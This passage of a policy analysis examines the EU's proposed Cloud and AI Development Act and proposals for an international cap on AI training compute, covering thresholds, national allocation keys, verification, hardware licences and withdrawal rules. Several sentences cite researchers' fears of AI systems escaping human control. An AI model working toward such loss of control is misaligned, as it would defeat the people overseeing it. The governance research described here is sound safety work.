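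Host governments could help with part of the count. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysia could use those figures to check how many chips it hosts and roughly how heavily they are used, but it would still need the operators' customer records to find out who uses them.

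## The EU's goal for computing capacity

The EU is aiming for a minimum level of computing capacity on its own territory, whereas the American quotas were upper limits that one government set for others. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a draft law published on 3 June, aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years, reach the capacity the EU needs by 2035, and balance new sites across member states. But the draft doesn't divide the increase among states or oblige anyone to achieve it.

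### Too little capacity in too few places

*Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (EPRS), describes the proposal as a response to two linked problems, the EU's shortage of computing capacity and its dependence on foreign companies for cloud services. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

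The industry usually states capacity in megawatts or gigawatts (GW), the electric power that data centres can draw. Mondaq's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives With New Energy Obligations*, a legal briefing, forecasts that demand will grow from about 10 GW to about 35 GW by 2030. It estimates that tripling capacity would require around €200 billion of investment, most of it private. Tripling 10 GW would add 20 GW, at roughly €10 billion per GW. Even if the EU reached 30 GW on time, in 2031 to 2033, its capacity would be below the demand forecast for 2030.

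Computing capacity is concentrated in Frankfurt, Paris, Amsterdam and Dublin, as Simmons & Simmons note in *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). The Commission argues that this raises costs, slows connections for distant regions and gives their businesses unequal opportunities. The aim of spreading capacity more evenly conflicts with the aim of tripling it, though, because the quickest way to triple it may be to build where companies already want to.

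### What states would have to do

Each state would have to adopt a national cloud and AI strategy within a year of the law's entry into force. Under Article 7, the strategy would have to include measures to support data centres and to invest in large AI facilities. The state would have to notify the Commission of it within three months and reassess it at least every three years using performance indicators, which the article doesn't specify. A state that already has an adequate strategy would not need a new one.

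These strategies resemble the national energy and climate plans, which must give a figure for 2030, but the cloud and AI strategies need not give any figure for capacity. The Commission would therefore have no pledges to add up and could not calculate an ambition gap. Its task is to monitor whether states adopt and revise their strategies.

States would also have to designate acceleration zones, areas where data centres can get permits faster. The state would carry out the planning and environmental assessments for the whole zone in advance and issue a common permit. A developer would need further permits only for what the common permit doesn't cover, and the procedure could take at most 12 months from a complete application. When designating a zone, a state should also analyse the zone's energy needs so that grid companies can plan for them.

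Designating a zone is the firmest duty in this part of the proposal, and the Commission could bring infringement proceedings against a state that ignored it. But the draft sets no minimum size, so one small zone would be enough to comply. The duty also applies only where data centre capacity is already being deployed, so a state that attracts no data centres might not have to designate a zone, even though geographic balance is meant to help such states. Zones are also due six months before the strategies that ought to explain them, which is odd.

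The Commission could designate individual data centres as strategic projects, which would make it easier for them to get public support. A project must meet at least two of five criteria:

- It supports essential public services such as healthcare or research.
- It is highly sustainable or innovative.
- It helps keep the electricity grid stable.
- It uses chips, servers or quantum computers designed or made in the EU.
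- It addresses a major shortage of compute in an area that the Commission has identified, and contributes significantly to the local economy.

An ordinary data centre in an underserved region would meet only the last of these and fail to qualify. A data centre in Frankfurt with European chips and an innovative cooling system could qualify without easing any regional shortage. The Commission also has to choose from the projects that applicants put forward, which can leave some member states out. For example, the EU's call for interest in AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites for AI, drew 76 responses covering 60 sites in 16 member states, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. The other 11 states had no site under consideration.

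The rules for frontier AI projects contain the nearest thing to a national contribution. At least three states must take part in such a project and pool computing time for it. The EU would then at least match their combined contribution, as long as its share of time on Europe's public supercomputers allows. If three states gave 10, 6 and 4 million chip-hours, the EU would add at least 20 million. States decide for themselves whether to join and how much to give.

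### What the legal text leaves out

The tripling appears in the explanatory memorandum, which accompanies the proposal but would not become law. Article 3 refers to reinforcing capacity to meet growing demand, and the articles on data centres set no figure or deadline for that increase. Some summaries don't make this clear. Mondaq's briefing says the act "commits" to at least tripling capacity, and Mondaq's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* gives the deadline as 2030. The official summary in the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* more accurately calls the tripling an aim.

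| Element | Renewable energy target for 2030 | Cloud and AI Development Act, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared target | 42.5%, in the law | Tripling, in the memorandum only |
| Unit | Share of final energy consumption | Undefined |
| National contribution | Each state proposes a figure | None required |
| Allocation key | Indicative formula | None |
| Reference points | 2022, 2025 and 2027 | None |
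| Corrective step | Additional national measures, or measures at EU level | The Commission may recommend measures |

Article 15 requires the Commission to monitor the computing capacity available in the EU, the demand for data centre capacity, and the gap between them. The Commission may also work with the states to identify underserved areas, which could then become acceleration zones. One of the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law, allows the Commission to recommend ways to close the gap. The proposal doesn't require states to follow these recommendations or to explain why they haven't.

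The monitored gap would also be a poor measure of whether the EU was on course to triple its capacity. Suppose that capacity is 10 GW and demand is 15 GW, a gap of 5 GW. If capacity rises to 30 GW and demand to 35 GW, the EU has tripled its capacity, but the gap is still 5 GW. If a slump in the AI industry instead cuts demand to 10 GW, the gap disappears with nothing built. The gap is useful for deciding where to build, but it can't replace a fixed target for judging governments.

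The Commission would review the whole law five years after it enters into force. The tripling would be due at about the same time, so the review would come too late to correct much.

### The Digital Decade programme

The monitoring would build on the Digital Decade Policy Programme, which the EU adopted in December 2022. The programme sets common targets for 2030 in digital skills, infrastructure, business and public services. Two of these targets relate to compute. At least 75% of EU companies should use cloud services, big data or AI, and the EU should have at least 10,000 edge nodes, which are small computing sites close to their users.

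Each state draws up a national roadmap with the measures it plans and the progress it expects. The Commission reports on the results every year and can recommend further measures. The programme has no formula for identifying which roadmaps are too weak, so a lagging government is even less accountable than under the renewables system.

The Commission issued its latest State of the Digital Decade report in June 2026 (Buza and Vaithyanathan, *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, 2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that 37% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, compared with 66% in Finland (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*). The 37% gives some indication of progress, but it isn't directly comparable with the 75% target, because companies that use only cloud services also count towards the target.

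The programme has no target for computing power or data centre capacity. Its target for edge nodes is a number of sites, regardless of how much computing each does. Article 15 would therefore have the Commission track capacity under a programme that sets no target for it.

The recital that mentions recommendations also contains a request for the Commission to review the programme's targets. That review may be the simplest way to turn the tripling into a shared target. Lawmakers could add a capacity figure to the programme, with a unit and a baseline, and require each national roadmap to include a contribution towards it.

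### The positions in Parliament and the Council

Diego Solier, a Spanish conservative, and Reinier van Lanschot, a Dutch Green, lead Parliament's work on the proposal as its two rapporteurs. They presented a joint draft report on 11 November 2026. On capacity, they want faster and more predictable permits, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They also want authorities to inform local communities before selecting a zone, and those communities to benefit directly.

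The draft is more ambitious about who controls cloud services. The industry association techUK writes in its analysis, *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, that the rapporteurs would replace much of the states' freedom to set security levels for public services with a common EU list. They would also extend the assessments to critical activities of private companies. Neither Matheson nor techUK mentions any amendment on national shares of capacity.

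The Council, where national governments negotiate, has its own draft. techUK reports that this draft excludes defence and national security from the law's scope. It doesn't report anything about national capacity. Governments have little reason to ask for binding contributions that they would have to meet themselves.

The text can still change. Matheson expected a committee debate on 1 December, a committee vote in mid-March 2027 and a vote of the full Parliament in April. Parliament and the Council must then agree on a final version. Solier emphasises attracting private money and connecting projects to the grid. "We do not want data centres without power," he said in Málaga, according to Sur in English's *EU aims to boost tech sector with more investment and less bureaucracy*.

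### Dividing 20 gigawatts

In an invented example of such a division, three states must together add 20 GW, the amount the EU would add if it tripled a capacity of 10 GW. Westland is rich but its grid is crowded. Northland has plenty of spare clean power, and Eastland is poorer and has the worst shortage of computing capacity.

Their allocation key gives a weight of 40% to GDP, 40% to spare clean grid capacity and 20% to the present shortage. Westland has 50% of the group's GDP, 20% of its spare clean grid capacity and 30% of its shortage:

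0.4 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.2 × 30% = 34%

Its contribution is 34% of 20 GW, or 6.8 GW. The same calculation for all three gives:

| State | GDP | Spare clean grid | Shortage | Combined share | Contribution (GW) | Pledge (GW) | Missing (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westland | 50% | 20% | 30% | 34% | 6.8 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Northland | 30% | 50% | 20% | 36% | 7.2 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Eastland | 20% | 30% | 50% | 30% | 6.0 | 6 | 0 |
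| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20.0 | 17 | 3.0 |

The pledges add up to 17 GW, leaving an ambition gap of 3 GW. Without a key, nobody could say which countries should close the gap, and Northland could defend its pledge because its 29% share of the pledged capacity is close to its 30% share of the group's GDP. Under the key, Northland should add most of the missing capacity because it has the best grid.

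Northland could respond by disputing the weights. If GDP counted for 60% and the grid for 20%, the contributions would be 8.0, 6.4 and 5.6 GW. Westland would be 2 GW short and Northland only 1.4 GW, while Eastland would be 0.4 GW over. The total gap would still be 3 GW. Since every government can do this arithmetic, the states would need to agree on the weights before anyone made a pledge.

The grid measure could also reward governments for neglecting their grids, because a country that builds few power lines has little spare capacity and the key therefore assigns it a smaller share of the target. One remedy is to measure what each grid could supply after reasonable investment, much as the EU's renewables formula uses modelled potential, though governments would then argue about the model.

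Eastland has 20% of the group's GDP but must host 30% of the new capacity. At €10 billion per GW, its 6 GW would cost €60 billion, while its share of the total cost would be €40 billion if the group divided it by GDP. If public money paid for the buildings, the other two members could cover the €20 billion difference. For private projects, they could help with the grid instead.

Suppose all three countries accept their contributions, but companies build 10 GW in Westland, 4 GW in Northland and 6 GW in Eastland. The group reaches its 20 GW target, but Northland is 3.2 GW below its contribution. Northland could buy credit from Westland, as EU states do with renewable energy. That trade would be acceptable if the aim was to increase total capacity, but it would defeat the aim of geographic balance. Lawmakers would therefore have to decide which aim takes priority before allowing transfers.

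### What a megawatt measures

Megawatts show how large a data centre's electricity supply is, but not how much AI computing it can do. Assume that an H100 chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.25 kilowatts. Four data centres of 100 megawatts could then provide very different amounts of AI compute:

| Data centre of 100 megawatts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| File storage and websites only | Close to 0 |
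| H100s, half of the space empty | 40,000 |
| H100s, fully equipped | 80,000 |
| Newer chips with twice the computing per watt, fully equipped | 160,000 |

If contributions were set in megawatts, a state could meet its contribution with buildings that contain no AI chips. A state that waited for better chips might provide twice the computing power with the same electricity supply and get no extra credit.

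Countries could also disagree about what a target in megawatts should include. If a data centre draws 100 megawatts and uses 1.5 watts in total for every watt that reaches its computers, the computers get about 67 megawatts. If better cooling lowers the ratio to 1.2, they get 83. A target based on total power would give the data centre the same credit in both cases, while one based on the computers' power would reward the better cooling. The European Data Centre Association has asked for consistent definitions across states, according to Data Centre & Network News' *EUDCA welcomes European cloud and AI plans*. Such definitions would be even more necessary for a target divided among countries than for the current proposal.

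Article 15 already has this problem. It uses "compute capacity" for what the EU has and "data centre capacity" for demand. If the Commission measured the first in FLOP/s and the second in megawatts, it couldn't subtract one from the other to find the gap.

Reliable data may be hard to get in any unit. *Why the EU's Data Center Boom Is a Black Box* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses an investigation that found many operators fail to report the energy and water figures required by EU rules. A confidentiality clause, added after industry lobbying, keeps figures for individual sites from the public. Jahangir also cites researchers in the Netherlands who found some data centres running well below capacity. Using their spare capacity would increase the amount of computing done in the EU without increasing capacity in megawatts.

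Figures in megawatts are still useful because grid companies need them for planning and an inspector can compare an operator's claim with its grid connection. A sensible system would collect both megawatts and a measure of computing speed.

### Whether states should have shares

The arguments for national shares are accountability and geographic balance. If the EU missed a collective target, no single government would be at fault, as with renewable energy. With national shares, parliaments and journalists could check their own government's progress against a figure. A national share could also lead a finance ministry to pay for power lines in a region that investors have ignored.

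Binding national targets for computing capacity could work even though companies build most data centres and choose sites for cheap power, fast connections and nearby customers. Companies also build most wind farms, but governments influenced those investments through subsidies and permits, and nearly every state met its binding renewables target for 2020.

Subsidies would be riskier here. Three governments trying to meet their shares could compete for the same data centre with tax breaks. The winner would pay for a data centre that would have been built in the EU anyway, adding nothing to the total. Wind farms compete for sites and customers too, but a large technology company has far more bargaining power than a typical wind developer. The subsidy might also do little to make the EU more independent. A data centre that an American cloud company builds in Eastland counts as EU capacity but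 leaves the EU as dependent on foreign providers as before.

States also differ in their power and water supplies, and using these for data centres has drawbacks. Suppose a country consumes 100 terawatt-hours of energy a year, 30% of it renewable, and gains 1 GW of data centres that use 8 terawatt-hours. If that electricity comes from gas, the country's renewable share falls to 27.8%. Meeting its computing contribution could therefore make the country fall behind on its renewables contribution. Euronews' *What is the EU doing to regulate data centre expansion?* (2026) warns that the expansion will increase resource use and environmental harm. A key that weighs clean grid capacity reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, particularly where cooling water is scarce.

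The case for binding shares seems fairly strong for what governments control, but weak for finished data centres. A state could commit to preparing sites for a set number of gigawatts by a set date, with permits granted and grid connections available. In the example, Northland would have met its contribution if it had prepared sites for 7.2 GW, even if companies had used only 4 GW. It would have failed if developers had been waiting for power lines that it had promised to get built.

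## A worldwide ceiling on AI compute and how it could be divided

While the EU tries to build more computing capacity, some researchers want governments to limit it worldwide. They fear that developers will soon train AI systems that nobody can control, and compute is the input that governments can measure most easily. No treaty sets such a limit. The main proposals mostly cap the size of a single training run and don't appear to contain a formula for national shares, so the shares worked out below are illustrative.

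### What the proposals would limit

Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is one of the first drafts of such a treaty. States would ban the development, possession and use of any AI system that takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP to build, and would regulate systems above 10²¹ FLOP. They would report their own large concentrations of chips and meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the limit. The draft commits states to negotiate an inspectorate in good faith but does not create one. A companion paper, Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), proposed two steps, neither of which happened. The United States and the United Kingdom would first cap compute at home, and most major AI powers would then sign the treaty within a year of the UK's AI safety summit in November 2023.

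Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give far more detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation, and want to stop developers from building superintelligence (AI much better than people at every mental task) until somebody knows how to make it safe. Their draft would also prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could use up to 10²³ FLOP to train existing systems further. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

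Under this draft, the United States and China would initially form an Executive Council in which each has a veto. The head of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes tools for a pause rather than a full treaty. Some would be built into the hardware. For example, a chip could count its own operations and stop once it had used up its licence, until a regulator issued a new one. Other tools are legal, such as export controls, a worldwide chip register and production quotas.

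Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that developers planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP notify their government and assess the risks. They might eventually need its permission, but the proposal sets no fixed prohibition. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would check each state's rules. States without certified rules could not import advanced chips, a trade measure like the Montreal Protocol's. Belfield also wants the United States and its allies to carry out the largest training runs together.

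*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in several proposals, including two more plans from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Prohibited above (FLOP) | Regulated or monitored above (FLOP) | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ | None |
| Belfield, 2024 | No fixed limit | 10²⁶ | None |
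| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁴ | 10²² | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents (1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10²⁵, cited as an example | – | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, cited as an example |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, ban above 10²⁰ |

The highest compute limit in the proposed prohibitions is 1,000 times the lowest. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is 20 times the lowest limit and a fiftieth of the highest. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti's 2023 text would make it illegal to use any of them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using them, partly because developers have already published the weights of many and cannot recall those weights.

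Where a proposal limits both size and speed, the speed limit can matter more. A cluster running at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the most that *A Narrow Path* allows, matches the rated speed of about 10,000 H100s and would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Under Aguirre's limit, a cluster could reach that total in less than four months.

Two limits of 10²⁴ FLOP can still differ in how they count operations. Miotti counts operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now usually train with shorter numbers, which chips process faster, and a developer could argue that those operations don't count. Scher and colleagues close this loophole by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

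### Limits that need no division

A limit on the size of a training run applies to each run separately, so countries don't have to divide it among themselves. Malta and the United States would face the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. But this does not cap total compute, and a country with enough chips could carry out a thousand runs just below the limit.

Costs are the only thing that Scher and colleagues clearly divide among countries. Members of the Executive Council would pay for the inspections and other joint work according to a scale of contributions that they set themselves.

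A cap on chip production would raise the question of each country's share. Scher and colleagues would let the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow countries to replace old chips and expand modestly, but not to stockpile chips before leaving the agreement. They don't specify who would receive the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to proposing national shares. Countries or blocs would assign production quotas to their own manufacturers under an international agreement, much as OPEC members coordinate their oil output. They don't explain how to divide world production among those countries or blocs.

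Very few companies would need a production quota. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Scher and colleagues believe that only two or three factories can run the process used to make most of them. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce the fast memory that the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Belfield points out that many steps in this supply chain have only one to three companies, while each nuclear-related good under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. China is building its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

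So few factories make AI chips that a country's production quota would be a poor guide to how many it uses. Taiwan might hold most of the quota but use only a small part of what it made. A cap on production therefore needs a second division, among buyers. Without one, the chips would go to whoever paid most, mainly large American technology companies, and ownership would probably remain much as it is now. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention quotas for individual buyers that reflect security and development needs, but again give no formula. The uniform American country caps of 2025 would not be a good model for a treaty.

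Taiwan also poses a diplomatic problem, because China claims it as part of its territory and would object to its signing as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for international nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency even though it isn't a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

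### Dividing 100 units

Suppose governments cap the world's stock of AI chips at its present level and call that level 100 units. The table divides the units among the United States, China and the rest of the world.

| Allocation key | United States | China | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present stock, by owner | 78 | 5 | 17 |
| GDP at market exchange rates | 26 | 17 | 57 |
| Population | 4 | 17 | 79 |
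| Equal mix of the three | 36 | 13 | 51 |

The first row is the least certain, because public data do not show how many chips each country has. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of 20.2 million chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The table treats all the traced chips as American and the remaining 3.4 million as non-American. Either assumption could be partly wrong, so the true American share might be higher or lower than 78. Counting chips by location would also change the result, since American companies own data centres abroad. The GDP and population rows use rounded recent figures.

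The American share ranges from 4 to 78 units, while China gets 17 units on either GDP or population. China might still argue about which GDP figures to use, because its economy is larger than the American one when adjusted for local prices. On that measure, China would get about 20 units and the United States about 15. If each of the three chose the row that gave it the most, their claims would add up to 174 units.

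Cutting the United States from 78 units to 36 would mean giving up about 8.5 million chips, which no American government is likely to accept. It would be easier to leave existing chips where they are and divide only the replacements. Assume that a fifth of the stock wears out every year, and that factories make 20 new units a year and distribute them according to GDP:

| Years after the start | United States | China | Rest of the world |
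|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 5 | 17 |
| 1 | 67.6 | 7.4 | 25.0 |
| 3 | 52.6 | 10.9 | 36.5 |
| 5 | 43.0 | 13.1 | 43.9 |

No country has to destroy a working chip, and the shares still move most of the way towards the GDP key within five years. The 20 new units would have to be measured in computing power rather than number of chips, because the same number of newer, faster chips would raise the total. The United States would still lose almost half of its stock, so it would need another reason to agree, such as confidence that China was keeping to its own limit.

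"Rest of the world" also groups together countries with different interests. Dividing the ceiling by population, for example, would favor India over Switzerland. The EU could take a joint share and redivide it among its members, as it did under the Kyoto Protocol.

### Fixed ratios among rival navies

Rivals have accepted fixed, unequal shares of military power before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five countries limited the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and aircraft carriers. The limits for capital ships followed a ratio of roughly 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67.

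| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the five-country total | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 31% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 31% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 18% | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 10% | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10% | 60,000 |

Negotiators based each country's share mainly on the fleet it already had or was building. Japan asked for 70% of the American tonnage but accepted 60% in return for a promise by the United States and Britain not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for setting limits below what countries already have, because it listed by name the ships that navies had to scrap. Each country also declared its capital ships and gave notice when it replaced one.

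The treaty stopped the race in battleships, but the navies shifted their effort to ship types without a total limit. For example, the treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and all five navies built cruisers at or near that limit. In 1930, after eight years of competition in cruisers, destroyers and submarines, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on totals for those types too.

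By then many Japanese officers saw the lower ratio as humiliating. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the treaty ended for all five countries at the end of 1936. Less than a year later, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

A ceiling on compute could go wrong in the same two ways. If it covered only the most advanced chips, countries would buy more of the weaker ones. If it covered only new training runs, developers would put more work into improving existing systems, which is why Scher and colleagues include a separate limit on that work. A fixed ratio would probably also become outdated faster for chips than for battleships. By the figures above, China owns about 7% as many chips as the United States, but dividing the ceiling by GDP would entitle it to 65% as many. If China accepted something in between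 and then built up its own chip industry, it would soon object that its share was too small, as Japan did. A scheduled review of the ratio would let it seek a larger share without leaving the agreement.

### A yearly cycle for chips

Dividing a ceiling among countries would need a procedure much like the ones for renewable energy and emissions. Several details in the sketch below come from the draft by Scher and colleagues, which has no national shares.

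| Step | What happens | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Each country lists its large clusters, with location and chip types | Within 120 days of the start, then every 90 days |
| National plan | It sets out which chips it will buy, sell and retire | Once a year, before manufacturers accept orders |
| Report | It accounts for every transfer, broken chip and loss | 14 days before a transfer; every 90 days for the rest |
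| Inspection | Inspectors compare the declarations with factory records and visit sites | Continuously at large sites, at short notice elsewhere |
| Correction | The country switches off any excess, under supervision | Within days |

Suppose a country has 9.5 units and a limit of 10. It plans to buy 1.5 and retire 0.8, which would bring it to 10.2, so the inspectors reject the last 0.2 units of the order before the factory ships them. If the inspectors later find 0.3 undeclared units, about 60,000 chips, the country must switch off the same amount and gets no deliveries until it explains where the undeclared chips came from.

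Letting countries transfer, borrow and save shares works for emissions, but would need stricter rules for compute. A country could safely transfer an unused share to another if inspectors had access to both countries, since the total stays the same. Borrowing from next year's share would let a country exceed its limit now, and the extra chips might do damage that a smaller stock next year could not repair. Saving unused shares has a similar drawback, because a country could stay below its limit for several years and then far exceed it all at once.

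### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: making sure chips in declared facilities aren't used for anything forbidden, tracking new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. They consider the first two technically feasible. Inspectors can have a declared facility's power cut if they can't tell what it is doing, and a factory can stop making chips if inspectors can't track them.

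Finding undeclared chips is the weakest part. Very large data centres are hard to hide, and governments can also draw on sales records, permits and whistleblowers. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, and are even harder to find when a country is deliberately hiding them. The facilities located in Epoch's public survey contained only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but how much better is not public.

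The study leaves out legal and political obstacles, including how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the main international proposals depend on technical mechanisms that don't yet exist in a form governments could rely on. Scher and colleagues expect reliable monitoring inside chips to take another two to five years to develop, and would station inspectors in data centres until then. The inspectors' task is getting harder, though. Training has needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished system does, so restricting chips to slow connections could in principle prevent training. But Al Ramiah and colleagues report that researchers at Google DeepMind have cut the connection speed needed for large-scale training by a factor of about 100.

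Small hidden sites matter much less for a national share than for a limit on training runs. A country with 17 of the 100 units has about 3.4 million chips, so hiding another 10,000 would put it 0.3% over its share and hardly affect the balance between countries. But those 10,000 chips could complete a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day. Inspectors could therefore verify the division of the world's chips fairly well and still miss the training runs that the treaty was meant to prevent.

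### A dangerous run cannot be repaid

When a country exceeds its emissions limit, the excess is deducted from its later allowance, multiplied by 1.08 in the EU and by 1.3 under the Kyoto Protocol. This makes sense for carbon dioxide because a tonne avoided next year largely makes up for an extra tonne now. It makes less sense for AI compute because a training run leaves behind a system that its developer can keep and copy. Doing less training next year doesn't remove that system, and an order to delete the weights would be nearly impossible to verify.

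A country can also breach the limit in less time than any reporting cycle takes. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at a realistic but optimistic speed, would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 100,000 H100s would take less than three hours. A declaration every 90 days would only show afterwards that the country had owned enough chips to do it.

Checks therefore have to come before the run. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP must submit its code, data and an estimate of the compute, and may start only after the inspectors approve in writing. Either the American or the Chinese inspector can refuse, which protects both sides but lets one government obstruct the other's legitimate projects. The hardware licences described by Al Ramiah and colleagues would avoid some of these disputes, because a chip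 would stop when its allowance ran out. But they warn that a developer might get around limits on individual chips by splitting a large run into smaller ones, so a regulator would have to look at many chips together.

Penalties would still help deter violations if governments agreed on them in advance. They would have to be severe, because a smaller chip allowance the following year would hardly discourage a country that expected a decisive advantage from a forbidden system.

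### A fixed limit gets looser

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, after two years, the same number of FLOP could train a system that would have needed nine times as many at the start.

| Years after signing | What 10²⁴ FLOP achieves, in FLOP at the start | Limit that would hold ability constant (FLOP) |
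|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²² |

After a little more than four years, a run small enough to escape monitoring under that draft would match a run at the limit today. This estimate relies on a historical average, but progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

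Miotti expects governments to lower the limit at their yearly meetings. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts lower it whenever tests show that a system has reached a given level of ability with less compute than before. Belfield expects his threshold to rise over time, since he wants governments to examine only the few largest systems, whatever they can do. The limit should therefore fall if governments want to hold AI at a fixed level of ability, and rise if they want to supervise only the most advanced systems.

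As the limit fell, inspectors would soon have to search for ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually for ordinary computers. To keep pace with a ninefold gain over two years, the threshold for a declared facility would have to fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, including work on more efficient training and better chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Their reasoning is consistent, but governments would have to monitor what researchers study and publish, which many people would find harder to accept than a register of chips.

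A division of chips has the same weakness. If American developers are one year ahead in algorithms, 26 American units do as much as 78 units elsewhere. Countries could keep exactly to their shares while the balance of what they can do with their chips shifted.

### How such an agreement might end

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a limit on training begin with a fixed period, after which a new organisation would specify when developers could safely resume. He also recommends letting governments withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. He assumes that, without technical means to stop one another, large powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. They would also want a way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly.

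Finke suggests four months' notice for withdrawal, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement acquired enough chips to catch up, members could leave before it finished building. The notice period protects members against outsiders better than against one another. A member that leaves already has its data centres and could start a forbidden run the day after the notice expired. The other members would have four months to respond, compared with two years in the naval treaty. A longer notice period would give more warning, but it might also tempt a government to break the agreement rather than wait.

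### Objections from leaders and followers

Countries that are behind can object that a ceiling freezes the leaders' advantage, and the present-stock row in the table supports this objection. A limit on training runs could also freeze it, because the leaders keep the large systems they have already trained. Supporters can reply that the limit holds the leaders back too, while everyone else may still catch up to it. Miotti's draft commits states to sharing the benefits of safe AI, but the commitment is vague. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives members access to chips that outsiders can't buy, which means little to a country that can't afford them. Dividing replacement chips by GDP or population would answer the objection more convincingly.

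American critics can make nearly the opposite objection, that a ceiling would give away the American lead. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would do so. They put the lead at about six months over the nearest Chinese company, and Finke puts it at seven. By those estimates, the United States would give up about half a year's advantage in exchange for assurance that China had stopped too. That is a good trade for someone who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, but not for someone who thinks the main danger is China getting ahead. The lead could matter more if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, but that would also increase the danger of losing control.

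How far each objection applies depends on the design. Dividing chips by present stock preserves the United States' lead, while a common limit on training runs erodes it. Negotiators might combine the two by letting the United States keep a larger stock of chips for running existing systems while holding every country to the same limit on training new ones.

The objection that nobody could enforce a ceiling is partly right. The United States and China could put great pressure on most other countries by withholding chips, as Belfield's import rule would, but neither can force the other to comply. Each can only threaten to resume its own training, which works only if it discovers the other's breach in time. It probably would at large data centres with inspectors inside, but it might not at small undeclared sites, which better algorithms make more useful every year. A ceiling would therefore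 be easier to enforce if governments agreed on it soon, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.
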